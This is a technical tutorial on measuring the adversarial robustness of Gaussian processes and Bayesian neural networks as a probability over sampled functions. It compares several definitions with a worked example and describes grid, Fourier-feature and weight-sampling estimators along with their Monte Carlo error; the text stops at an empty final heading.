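# Adversarial robustness of stochastic models as a probability over sampled functions

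## What does it mean for a model to be a distribution over functions?

A Gaussian process or a Bayesian neural network is a probability distribution over functions. Each draw from it gives a different function, with a single output for each input. The adversarial robustness of such a model therefore depends on how likely a randomly drawn function is to change its output by more than a set amount, δ, somewhere close to a given input. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) posed the question in this form in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*. For safety-critical uses, they wanted guarantees that accounted for the model's remaining uncertainty after training.

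### Adversarial perturbations of a fixed model

An ordinary trained neural network is one fixed function. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to its input, chosen to make the output wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for the ones that maximised the network's prediction error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example in much the same way, as an input that is very close to a natural one and that the network gets wrong.

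Defining "close" requires a measure of distance and a limit, the perturbation size ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the max norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which limits the change in each pixel to ε. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, they changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. With 10,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.007, the output shifts by 7, though no individual input has moved noticeably. Random noise of the same size shifts the output much less because most of its contributions cancel. In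 their experiments on handwritten digits, a network trained with random noise of ±ε on each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

A fixed function is robust at a test input x* if no input within ε of x* changes the output by more than δ. Under a distribution over functions, some sampled functions meet this condition and others don't, so the model's robustness at x* is the probability that a sampled function meets it. The perturbation is still the worst case for whichever function is sampled.

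### Gaussian processes

The standard reference is Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, and its chapter *Regression* has the definition and formulas that follow. A Gaussian process (GP) is a collection of random variables such that any finite number of them are jointly normal. Here the random variables are the function values f(x), one for each possible input x. A mean function and a kernel determine the whole distribution. The kernel k(x, x') is the covariance between f(x) and f(x'), and a common choice is the squared exponential:

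k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / 2ℓ²)

When x and x' are very close together, the kernel is close to 1 and the two outputs are almost the same. As the inputs move apart, the kernel falls towards 0 and the outputs become nearly independent. The constant ℓ is the length-scale, roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. The shorter the length-scale, the more the functions wiggle.

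Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior, and its mean is usually set to zero. Now suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with observed outputs y, each carrying independent noise of variance σ². Conditioning on them gives the posterior, which is again a GP, with mean m and covariance c:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

c(x, x') = k(x, x') − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x')

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each training input, ᵀ turns that column into a row, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The posterior covariance is the prior covariance minus a term for the information gained from the observations. It does not contain the outputs y, so for a fixed kernel the remaining uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken but not on the measured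 values.

A case small enough for pencil and paper will serve from here on. There is one input dimension, the length-scale is 1, so k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2), and there is a single noise-free observation, f(0) = 1. K is then just the number 1 and σ² is 0, so the formulas collapse to:

m(x) = exp(−x²/2)

c(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2) − exp(−x²/2) · exp(−x'²/2)

At the observed point, x = 0, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0. At the test input, x* = 1, the mean is exp(−1/2) = 0.607 and the variance is 1 − exp(−1) = 0.632, which gives a standard deviation of 0.795. Far from the observation, the mean and standard deviation return to their prior values of 0 and 1.

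### Drawing one function

The pair 0.607 and 0.795 describes how f(1) varies from draw to draw. An adversary exploits how a single function changes from x = 1 to x = 1.1, which the pair does not describe. To see that change, one has to draw f(1) and f(1.1) together.

The textbook recipe is to choose a set of inputs, fill in the covariance matrix for all pairs, and generate one random normal vector with that mean and covariance. For the two inputs 1 and 1.1 in the example, it reduces to two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂:

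f(1) = 0.607 + 0.795 z₁

f(1.1) = 0.546 + 0.835 z₁ + 0.069 z₂

Once z₁ and z₂ are drawn, the function's values at these two inputs are fixed. If z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, the sampled function falls by 0.09, from 1.40 at x = 1 to 1.31 at x = 1.1. If z₁ = −1 and z₂ = −2, it falls by 0.24, from −0.19 to −0.43. With δ = 0.2, the first function is robust to the move from 1 to 1.1 and the second is not. Because z₁ has almost the same weight in the formulas for f(1) and f(1.1), most of the uncertainty about f(1) is uncertainty about the height of the whole curve near x = 1, and it carries over almost entirely to f(1.1).

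A vector of this kind gives the function only at the inputs somebody listed beforehand. Wilson, Borovitskiy and Terenin (2020), in *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes*, work with the random function itself. Their approach takes a function from the prior and adds a correction that makes it agree with the data. In the running example the rule is:

posterior function(x) = g(x) + exp(−x²/2) · (1 − g(0)), where g is a draw from the prior

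The correction is the gap between the observation and the prior draw at x = 0, and it shrinks with distance from that point. Correcting a prior draw this way is useful when each new input depends on the last answer, as in a search for an adversarial perturbation, because the conventional method has to start over for every new batch of inputs. However, drawing from the prior can itself be computationally demanding, according to *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025), a dissertation on such methods.

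A sampled function also differs from the prediction that a GP user normally reports. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, point out that under a symmetric loss such as squared error, the best single answer in regression is the posterior mean. This is the mean output over all posterior draws, which in the example is the bell-shaped curve exp(−x²/2). However, when De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, write of a Bayesian classifier, they mean one function drawn at random from the posterior.

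### Bayesian neural networks and the wide limit

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights and biases instead of fixed values. With one sampled set of weights held fixed, the network computes one function, so the distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions. As with a GP, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, here over weights. A GP has the closed-form posterior above for regression with normal noise, but Cardelli and colleagues note that a BNN's posterior is generally intractable.

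A very wide neural network with random weights is approximately a Gaussian process (GP). The output of a network with one hidden layer of H units is a bias plus a sum of H independent, identically distributed terms, one per hidden unit. The variance of the output weights shrinks like 1/H, which keeps the variance of the sum bounded. For any finite set of inputs, the vector of outputs is likewise a sum of H independent, identically distributed vectors (plus the bias), so by the central limit theorem it becomes jointly normal as H grows. Joint normality at every finite set of inputs is the definition of a GP. Radford Neal published this result in 1996.

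With several hidden layers the argument is harder, because at any finite width the inputs to the second layer are only approximately normal. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) takes the layers to infinite width one after another. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves convergence when all layers widen together, provided the activation function (the nonlinearity each unit applies) grows no faster than a straight line. It also compares finite BNNs with the matching GPs on six datasets and finds close agreement on five. The problems were small because accurate sampling from a BNN posterior takes a lot of computation.

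Those theorems concern random networks before training. The posterior also converges under conditions on the likelihood. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) extends earlier convergence results to the network's derivatives. This matters for robustness because the derivative determines how much a very small perturbation can change the network's output.

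However, these limits are not enough to establish adversarial robustness, because agreement at every finite list of inputs does not guarantee agreement over a whole region, and an adversary can choose any input in the region. Matthews and colleagues say that their theory leaves out properties such as continuity and boundedness, which depend on uncountably many inputs. A bound on the largest difference between the network and a GP function over the region would help. If the two functions differ by at most g everywhere in the region, then their changes in output between any two inputs there differ by at most 2g.

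Bounds of this stronger type exist, but the good ones apply to few kinds of network. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, show that the largest gap shrinks like 1/√H on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations, which excludes the widely used ReLU, max(0, z). One earlier result they collect covers ReLU for inputs on a sphere, at a rate of roughly H to the power −1/(8d − 2), where d is the number of input dimensions. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, d is 784, and doubling the width improves the guarantee by about 0.01%. This is only an upper bound, so real networks may well converge much faster. Still, for finite ReLU networks, the GP is best treated as an approximation that needs checking.

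### The difference between two outputs

Robustness concerns changes in output, so the quantity to study is the difference f(x*) − f(x') between the test input and a perturbed input x'. Under a GP posterior the two values are jointly normal, and the difference of two jointly normal numbers is itself normal. Cardelli and colleagues build their analysis on this fact. For a single output it reads:

mean of the difference = m(x*) − m(x')

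variance of the difference = c(x*, x*) + c(x', x') − 2c(x*, x')

As x' ranges over all inputs, the differences also form a GP, because any finite set of them consists of linear combinations of jointly normal values.

For a prior with zero mean, the variance formula becomes k(x*, x*) + k(x', x') − 2k(x*, x'). De Palma and colleagues use its square root as a distance between inputs, so two inputs are near each other if the random functions rarely take very different values at them. This distance depends on the length-scale ℓ. With the squared exponential kernel and inputs 0.1 apart, the standard deviation of the difference under the prior is about 0.33 for ℓ = 0.3, 0.10 for ℓ = 1 and 0.033 for ℓ = 3.

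In the running example, with x* = 1 and x' = 1.1, the posterior figures are these:

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| f(1) | 0.607 | 0.795 |
| f(1.1) | 0.546 | 0.838 |
| f(1) − f(1.1) | 0.060 | 0.0795 |

Under the model, f(1) and f(1.1) are each very uncertain, but their difference is fairly certain, with a standard deviation a tenth of that of f(1). The two values have a correlation of 0.997, so the covariance term cancels most of their variance. Someone who had only the separate error bars and treated the values as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 1.15 for the difference and a 45% chance of a fall greater than 0.2.

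The correct figure is much lower, because a fall of 0.2 is (0.2 − 0.060)/0.0795 = 1.76 standard deviations above the mean fall. A normal variable exceeds that level with probability 0.04, so about 4% of the functions drawn from this posterior drop by more than 0.2 between x = 1 and x = 1.1. A rise of more than 0.2 is much rarer, about 0.05%, because the mean slopes downwards here. The 4% covers only the input 1.1. An adversary may choose any input within ε = 0.1 of x*, so the failure probability φ, which is the probability that the function moves too far at one or more of these inputs, is at least as large.

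## What can robustness mean for a distribution over functions?

About 4% of the functions in the running example fall by more than 0.2 between x = 1 and x = 1.1. To turn a figure like this into a measure of robustness, one has to decide whether rises count as well as falls, whether to compare each function with its own output at x* or with a fixed requirement, and whether to consider the sampled functions individually or only their average. Researchers have chosen differently, and in the running example the resulting probabilities range from 4% to 87%.

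### Failure of a sampled function

Cardelli and colleagues give two definitions. Under the first, which they call probabilistic safety, only drops count:

φ_drop = P(f(x*) − f(x') > δ for some x' in T)

Here P is the probability under the posterior and T is the set of allowed inputs around x*. If the model has several outputs, each one has its own φ_drop. (One line of their proof sketch reverses the subtraction, apparently by mistake, since the rest of the derivation uses f(x*) − f(x').)

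Their second definition, probabilistic invariance, covers changes in any direction and treats the outputs as one vector:

φ = P(‖f(x') − f(x*)‖ > δ for some x' in T)

The double bars stand for the size of the vector, which for a single output is the absolute value. From here on, φ means this unsigned version, and 1 − φ is the model's probabilistic robustness. Because T contains uncountably many inputs, these probabilities need a technical condition to be well defined. Cardelli and colleagues assume the process is separable, which means roughly that a function's values at some countable set of inputs determine its behavior over the whole region.

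In the running example, let T be the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 and δ be 0.2. Functions drawn from this posterior are nearly straight over such a short interval, so the largest change almost always occurs at one end. The joint normal distribution of f(0.9), f(1) and f(1.1) gives φ_drop = 4.0% and φ = 4.8%. The two are close because a function that drops steeply towards 1.1 also rises steeply towards 0.9, so including rises adds few new functions. The extra 0.8 percentage points come mainly from functions that curve enough to rise by more than 0.2 on the left while dropping by slightly less than 0.2 on the right.

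For BNNs, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace the threshold δ with a set S of safe outputs:

P_safe(T, S) = P(f(x) is in S for every x in T)

They describe S by linear constraints on the outputs, which can express an interval or the requirement that one class scores higher than every other class. In their introductory example, a BNN learns from noisy samples of y = x³, T runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and S runs from −5 to 5. In classification, they find the label that the averaged prediction assigns to x*, then let S contain all outputs for which that label scores highest.

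The failure probability is now 1 − P_safe, which can be very different from φ because S is the same for every function. Suppose S is the interval within 0.2 of the posterior mean at x* = 1, from 0.407 to 0.807. The standard deviation of f(1) is 0.795, so about 80% of the sampled functions are outside S at x* before any perturbation. About 87% are outside S somewhere in T, but fewer than 5% change by more than 0.2. With a fixed safe set, the failure probability therefore depends on both uncertainty about the function's height and its sensitivity to the input, whereas φ measures only the sensitivity.

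*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska et al., 2019) keeps the comparison with x* and applies it to classifiers in two ways. In the first, a sampled network fails if its class probabilities somewhere in T differ from those at x* by more than δ. In the second, the model also draws a label at random from its class probabilities, and it fails if the label at some x' in T differs from the label at x*. If every sampled network gives two classes 50% each throughout T, the model never fails the first test, because the probabilities don't change, but it is very likely to fail the second. The second test therefore includes noise in the labels as well as uncertainty about the weights.

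### Failure of the prediction

A user who sees only the averaged prediction may not care what individual functions do. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define decision robustness for this case, next to the sampled-function probability P_safe. They write ŷ(x) for the decision that minimises the expected loss at x, and call the decision robust if ŷ(x) is in S for every x in T. The version that Patanè and colleagues use for GPs has a threshold instead:

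‖ŷ(x') − ŷ(x*)‖ ≤ δ for every x' in T

With squared error, ŷ is the posterior mean. With a loss that treats all wrong labels alike, ŷ is the class with the highest averaged probability, and robustness means that this class stays the same throughout T. In both cases, averaging removes the randomness, so robustness is a yes-or-no property rather than a probability.

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, study a classifier that keeps the randomness in its prediction. For an input x', it draws one value from the GP's output distribution and returns the label +1 if the value is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. If the correct label is +1, the probability of an error at x' is

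P(f(x') < 0) = Φ(−m(x')/s(x'))

where m and s are the posterior mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This concerns one given x'. In their experiments, x' is an image moved a set distance towards the nearest training image of the other class, and they did not search the surrounding region. (They also derive an upper bound on the probability from the kernel.)

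If we treat the sign of f as a label in the running example, the probability of an error at x' = 1.1 is 26%. Most of these errors would occur without the perturbation, because the probability is already 22% at x* = 1 and only about 3.5% of the sampled functions are positive at 1 and negative at 1.1.

These are the results of all five definitions for the running example, with x* = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2:

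| Definition | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed failure probability | A sampled function drops by more than 0.2 somewhere in T | 4.0% |
| Unsigned failure probability | A sampled function changes by more than 0.2 somewhere in T | 4.8% |
| Safe output set | A sampled function is outside [0.407, 0.807] somewhere in T | 87% |
| Decision robustness | The posterior mean changes by at most 0.2 throughout T | Yes (largest change 0.06) |
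| Misclassification at one input | The value drawn at x' = 1.1 is negative | 26% |

### The order of the quantifiers

The misclassification probability applies to an input chosen in advance, while φ is the probability that a failure exists anywhere in T. Someone could try to close this gap by calculating the failure probability at each x' separately and taking the largest. The result is still only a lower limit:

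largest over x' in T of P(f fails at x') ≤ P(f fails at some x' in T)

A function that fails at a particular x' also fails somewhere in T, so the probability on the right is at least as large as the pointwise probability at any x'. Wicker and colleagues (2020) prove the same inequality for safe sets.

The left side describes an attacker who must choose x' before the model draws its function, and who picks the input that succeeds against the largest share of functions. The right side describes an attacker who sees the function first and can choose a different x' for each one. A fixed network has only one function, so the two attackers are equivalent.

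The probability that a sampled function fails at one or more points can be much higher than the probability that it fails at any given point. Cardelli and colleagues give an example with ten points whose outputs are independent and each safe with probability 0.85. All ten are safe with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197, so the probability of at least one failure is about 80%, compared with 15% at each point. With 50 such points, it would rise to 99.97%. If the ten outputs were instead perfectly correlated, the same functions would fail at every point and the overall failure probability would remain 15%.

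A GP with a smooth kernel is much closer to the correlated case when T is small. In the running example, the probability of a change greater than 0.2 is 4.0% at both x' = 0.9 and x' = 1.1. The two changes have a correlation of −0.98, so a function that fails at one end usually fails at the other, in the opposite direction. φ is therefore only 4.8%, whereas the probability of failure at one or both ends would be 7.9% if the changes were independent. The inputs between the ends add practically nothing to φ.

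Correlation helps less as T gets wider relative to the length-scale. Here T is 0.2 wide and the length-scale is 1. If the length-scale were 0.01, T would span 20 length-scales and each function would have many nearly independent chances to fail. Checking inputs one at a time would then give a figure far below φ, as in the ten-point example.

### When the sampled functions and their average disagree

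A model's average prediction can be robust even when most of its sampled functions fail. One example is f(x) = wx, where the slope w is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Positive and negative slopes cancel, so the mean is zero everywhere and the average prediction is robust for any ε and δ. However, a sampled function changes by |w|ε between x* and the edge of the region. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it fails when |w| > 0.5, so φ = 62%.

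The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose 90% of the functions are f(x) = 0 and the other 10% are f(x) = 100x, with x* = 0, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. The steep functions change by up to 10 and the flat ones don't change, so φ is 10%. The mean is 10x, which changes by up to 1, twice the threshold, so the averaged prediction is not robust. This happens because φ depends only on the fraction of functions that change by more than δ, while the mean also depends on how much they change.

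There are limits to this second kind of disagreement. The change in the mean is the average of the changes in the functions, so if φ is zero, the mean cannot change by more than δ either. For outputs that can't be negative, such as class probabilities, Wicker and colleagues also obtain a useful inequality in the 2020 paper:

averaged output at every x in T ≥ a · P(f(x) > a for every x in T)

If 90% of the sampled networks give the correct class a probability above 0.8 throughout T, then the average probability of that class is at least 0.72 throughout T, so no other class can have a higher average. This bound follows from Markov's inequality, which requires non-negative values. The paper states the bound without this condition, but it can fail for ordinary regression outputs, where a few extreme negative values can lower the mean without limit.

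A robust average does not guarantee that the sampled functions are robust, because opposite changes in their outputs can cancel completely. Researchers have published experiments on whether this happens in trained models.

### Random functions and random inputs

"Probabilistic robustness" has a second, unrelated meaning, in which the network is fixed and the perturbation is random. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) defines it as the probability that the label stays the same when x' is drawn from a given distribution over the region around x*, and also describes it as the proportion of perturbations that are not adversarial examples. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) likewise ask whether a fixed network meets a requirement with at least a given probability when its input is random. In φ, however, the function is random and the input is the worst one for that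 function, so the definition involves no distribution over inputs.

The linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues shows how much the effects of random and adversarial perturbations can differ. An adversary shifts the model's output by 7. If all the weights have magnitude 0.1 and each input moves by the same amount but in a random direction, the change in output has a standard deviation of only 0.07. With δ = 1, the adversarial perturbation always succeeds and random ones almost never do. The model is therefore almost 100% robust under Zhao's definition, extended from labels to a threshold δ. If every function in a posterior were like this one, φ would be 100%.

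Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary for large models in benign environments, where it is enough to keep the proportion of harmful perturbations below an acceptable level. In their 2019 paper, Cardelli and colleagues consider random-input measures potentially unsuitable for safety-critical uses, because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space. Both arguments are reasonable for the threats they address. An engineer who expects only sensor noise can use Zhao's measure, but a high value gives very little information about robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst input.

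Both the function and the input can also be random. If f is drawn from the posterior and x' is drawn independently from T, then f meets the requirement at x' with probability at least 1 − φ, because a function that meets it everywhere also meets it at the random input. A low φ therefore guarantees good average behaviour under noise, but the converse does not hold.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen et al., 2026) combines random weights with random input noise and an adversary. The method adds noise to the input many times, clusters the resulting outputs and averages within each cluster. For every perturbation up to a given size, the paper proves a lower bound on the probability that the final prediction falls in a specified region. This guarantee is pointwise because it fixes the perturbation before the random draws. The probability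 that one set of draws withstands all perturbations at once may be lower.

### Choosing a definition

If a system draws one function from the posterior and keeps it, φ is the appropriate measure, because an attacker may be able to study that function and find its weakness. With φ = 4.8%, about one deployment in 21 would have an input within ε of x* that changes the output by more than δ. The signed version is better when errors in only one direction cause harm, such as when underestimating a braking distance is dangerous but overestimating it is only inconvenient.

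If the system instead draws a new function for each query, the attacker has to choose the input before the draw, and the pointwise probability at the worst x' in T describes a single attempt. That probability should be compared with the error probability at the unchanged input x*. If the classifier in the running example draws independently each time, it gives x* two different labels on two queries 35% of the time. Over five queries, the probability of at least one error is 72% at x* = 1 and 77% at x' = 1.1, so the perturbation adds little to the errors that the random draws already cause.

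Decision robustness is the natural requirement for a system that reports or acts on the averaged prediction. A large φ does no direct harm if the functions' changes cancel, while the mean can shift even when φ is small, because a few extreme functions can move it. But the average must also be a sensible prediction. Figueiredo and colleagues describe a car at a junction that may either turn before another vehicle passes or wait for it. Averaging the two trajectories gives a path that corresponds to neither. This path could be stable under perturbation and still be useless for avoiding a collision.

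An audit of the posterior itself should use φ or P_safe. Cardelli and colleagues (2019) note that their measures do not depend on how the posterior is later turned into a decision, and Wicker and colleagues (2023) describe P_safe as the weighted proportion of networks that meet a specification. Both measures can expose uncertainty that the average hides. In the model f(x) = wx, a flat mean might suggest that the input has no effect, while φ = 62% shows that the direction of the effect is uncertain. φ is better for finding out whether the data have settled how the function responds to small changes. P_safe is better for checking an absolute requirement, such as an upper limit on the output, because a function that is steady at an unsafe value should fail that check.

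All of these definitions evaluate an existing posterior. Building robustness into the inference itself is a separate problem. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) proposes a "robust posterior" that does this, and claims that no earlier notion of adversarially robust probabilistic inference existed. That claim seems too strong, since Wicker and colleagues cite earlier work that trained BNNs with worst-case perturbations in the likelihood.

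## How is the failure probability estimated by sampling functions?

In the running example, φ could be calculated as 4.8% from the joint distribution at only three inputs because the functions are nearly straight across T. Most cases are harder, and Cardelli and colleagues point out that formulas for the largest value of a GP over a region exist only for a very limited class of GPs. The obvious alternative is to draw many functions, test each one, and report the fraction that fail.

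### Sampling a GP on a grid

The simplest test evaluates each function at a finite list of inputs. Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, call this exhaustive sampling. To estimate φ with it:

1. Lay a grid of M inputs over T, including x* and the edges of T.
2. Compute the posterior mean vector m and the M × M posterior covariance matrix C for the function's values on the grid.
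3. Factorise C as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal (the Cholesky decomposition).
4. Draw a vector z of M independent standard normal numbers and compute m + Lz. This is one sampled function, known only on the grid.
5. Count a failure if any of the M values differs from the value at x* by more than δ.

The procedure repeats steps 4 and 5 n times and estimates the failure probability as the number of failures divided by n. The draws have the right distribution because Lz has covariance LLᵀ, which is C.

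With the grid 0.9, 1 and 1.1 in the running example, each draw needs three normal numbers. The two changes in output are:

f(1.1) − f(1) = −0.060 + 0.040 z₁ + 0.069 z₂

f(0.9) − f(1) = 0.060 − 0.052 z₁ − 0.059 z₂ + 0.007 z₃

If z₁ = −2.3, z₂ = −0.6 and z₃ = 0, the function falls by 0.19 as the input moves to 1.1 and rises by 0.22 as it moves to 0.9. The rise exceeds δ = 0.2, so this function counts as a failure, but a grid that omits 0.9 would miss it. Among 10,000 draws, we would expect about 480 failures, with a standard deviation of about 21.

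Cardelli and colleagues ran this procedure on a regression problem with two inputs. They trained a GP with a squared exponential kernel on 128 points, whose labels were a noisy quadratic polynomial of the inputs, and chose the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood. They then compared the test inputs (0, 0) and (3, 3), using a square that extended 0.1 in every direction around each one as T. At (0, 0), the posterior mean has a saddle point and is nearly flat, and the variance is also flat. At (3, 3), the mean changes quickly and the variance is high.

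They drew 10,000 functions and evaluated them on an evenly spaced 45 × 45 grid (2,025 points) for thresholds δ between 0 and 0.2. The estimated failure probabilities decayed roughly exponentially as δ increased. They also computed a proven upper bound, which was higher at (3, 3) than at (0, 0) throughout this range. The bound was closer to the sampling estimate at (0, 0).

The paper calls the sampling result an "empirical under-approximation". A function that exceeds δ only between grid points counts as a success, so the probability of a failure on the grid can't be higher than φ. An estimate of that probability from 10,000 draws can still come out slightly above φ if, by chance, the draws contain too many failures.

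### Why grids fail in high dimension

Factorising C takes time proportional to M³. According to Wilson and colleagues, this usually limits exact sampling to several thousand points, although some kernels and regular grids permit faster methods. The 2,025-point grid is within the limit. A three-dimensional grid with 45 points per side would have 91,125 points, and the factorisation would take about 91,000 times as long.

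Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, give a formula for how large a grid has to be. To put every input in a d-dimensional cube of side r within a distance ζ of some grid point, it is enough to have

(1 + √d · r / 2ζ)^d points.

For r = 0.2 and ζ = 0.01, the formula gives 11 points in one dimension, about 229 in two and more than 10¹⁵ in ten. These are upper limits, but comparing volumes shows that the ten-dimensional cube needs at least 4 trillion points wherever they are placed. For a 28 × 28 image, a grid with two values per pixel has about 10²³⁶ points. Cardelli and colleagues therefore considered grid sampling infeasible for their GPs trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, even though they only perturbed small patches of each image.

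### Searching each sampled function

A grid is unnecessary if the sampled function is a formula that can be evaluated at any input. An optimiser can then search T for the worst point of each draw. The correction rule from Wilson and colleagues turns a prior draw g into a posterior draw, so what remains is to write g as a formula. Random Fourier features do this approximately, with a sum of N random cosine waves:

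g(x) = √(2/N) · Σ wⱼ cos(ωⱼx + bⱼ)

For the kernel in the running example, the weights wⱼ and frequencies ωⱼ are independent and standard normal, and the phases bⱼ are uniform between 0 and 2π. Averaged over the random frequencies and phases, the covariance of g(x) and g(x') is exactly exp(−(x − x')²/2). For another length-scale ℓ, the frequencies have a standard deviation of 1/ℓ.

Adding the correction gives a posterior draw whose derivative is also easy to write down. An optimiser starts from several points in T and uses the derivative to find the draw's highest and lowest values there. The draw fails if either value differs from the draw's value at x* by more than δ.

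*Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) combined these features with the correction rule, which comes from geostatistics. In the version that Do and colleagues describe, computation grows with the cube of the number of training points but only linearly with N, although the kernel is approximate. Do and colleagues measured the kernel error for N from 50 to 10,000, repeating each trial 1,000 times, and found that it shrank like 1/√N. Wilson and colleagues note that this rate doesn't depend on the input dimension. Even so, φ depends on small differences between nearby outputs, so it is worth increasing N to check that the estimate settles.

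The search can also miss the worst point, because a sampled function may have many peaks. Adebiyi, Do and Zhang (2024) developed a global search for functions drawn from a GP posterior in *Optimizing Posterior Samples for Bayesian Optimization via Rootfinding*. They report that the computation required grows almost linearly with dimension, and that the search finds the global optimum most of the time even with very few starting points. They designed it to choose the next experiment in an optimisation problem, where an occasional miss matters little, but in an estimate of φ, a miss can cause a failure to be counted as a success.

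### Sampling the weights of a BNN

A BNN is simpler in one respect, because a draw of the weights already gives a complete function. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli et al.) repeatedly draws a set of weights, checks the resulting network over T, and records whether it fails. One kind of check uses a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on the network's output over T, along with the inputs that produce the lowest and highest outputs. The other is a gradient-based attack, run separately against each sampled network.

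Each check can be slow, so the number of draws matters. They ask for an estimate within θ of the true probability, except with probability at most γ. By the Chernoff bound, the following number of draws is enough:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With θ and γ both set to 0.075, 292 draws are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 7.5 percentage points, with probability at least 92.5%.

Fewer draws are enough when the probability is close to 0 or 1, since the outcomes vary less. A bound due to Massart makes use of this but depends on the unknown probability itself. Cardelli and colleagues get around the problem by computing a confidence interval after each draw. If b is the upper end of a (1 − α) interval and is below one half, the requirement becomes:

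n > (2/9θ²) · ln(2/(γ − α)) · (3b + θ)(3(1 − b) − θ)

With α = 0.05 and b = 0.1, this is 171 draws. A similar formula gives 181 draws when the lower end of the interval is 0.9. For probabilities between about 0.23 and 0.79, the Chernoff number is smaller. The algorithm stops when it reaches the smaller of the two numbers.

These settings are precise enough to map where a model is mostly robust or mostly fragile, but too imprecise for small values of φ. An estimate of 4% with an error of up to 7.5 points is compatible with any value from 0 to 11.5%. To get within one point with 95% confidence, the Chernoff rule requires 18,445 draws, and even the Massart rule requires several thousand when φ is near 5%. The published experiments took an average of 120 seconds per image, and at that speed 18,445 draws would take at least two hours.

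The experiments compared three ways of approximating the posterior over weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) generates a chain of weight samples that approaches the true posterior in the long run. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, here a normal one. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a trained network. Cardelli and colleagues used the verifier to test networks with 512 hidden units that distinguished the digits 1 and 7. The verifier didn't scale well, so they allowed changes only within one patch of each of two images.

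Robustness fell as ε grew and as δ shrank, as it must. The change was smooth with variational inference and smoother with HMC. With dropout, robustness switched abruptly from almost 1 to almost 0, as if the BNN were a single fixed network. The three methods had similar accuracy, so this difference was hard to predict from ordinary test scores.

The experiments on larger problems used attacks and counted how often the label changed. On 50 images from the full set of digits, the dropout results again clustered near 0 and 1. Dropout did well against weak attacks, while HMC was relatively more robust against strong ones. In a second task, with two classes of traffic sign and a convolutional network of about 4.3 million weights, HMC was again the most robust but sometimes less accurate than the other two methods. Because the attacks can miss adversarial examples, these robustness figures are more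 likely to be too high than too low.

### Monte Carlo error

Even if every function is checked perfectly, the fraction that fails varies from one set of draws to the next. Its standard error is √(φ(1 − φ)/n), where φ is the true failure probability and n is the number of independent draws. If φ = 4%, 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and halving that takes four times as many draws. The formula doesn't include the input dimension, so high-dimensional inputs don't increase the number of functions needed, although they make each function harder to check.

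Seeing no failures does not show that φ is zero. The chance of no failures in n draws is (1 − φ)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once φ exceeds about 3/n. This gives a 95% upper limit on φ:

| Independent draws | Standard error if φ = 4% | Upper limit on φ after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 292 | 1.1 points | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 0.0003% |

Very small probabilities therefore take many draws to estimate. If φ is one in a million, a standard error of a tenth of φ takes about 100 million draws. Methods that prove a bound can avoid the need for so many draws. For BNNs, they do this by finding whole regions of weights that are certain to be safe.

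The Chernoff and Massart rules assume independent samples, but successive weight samples from HMC resemble one another. A thousand such samples may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. One remedy is to keep only samples that are far apart in the chain.

### Search error

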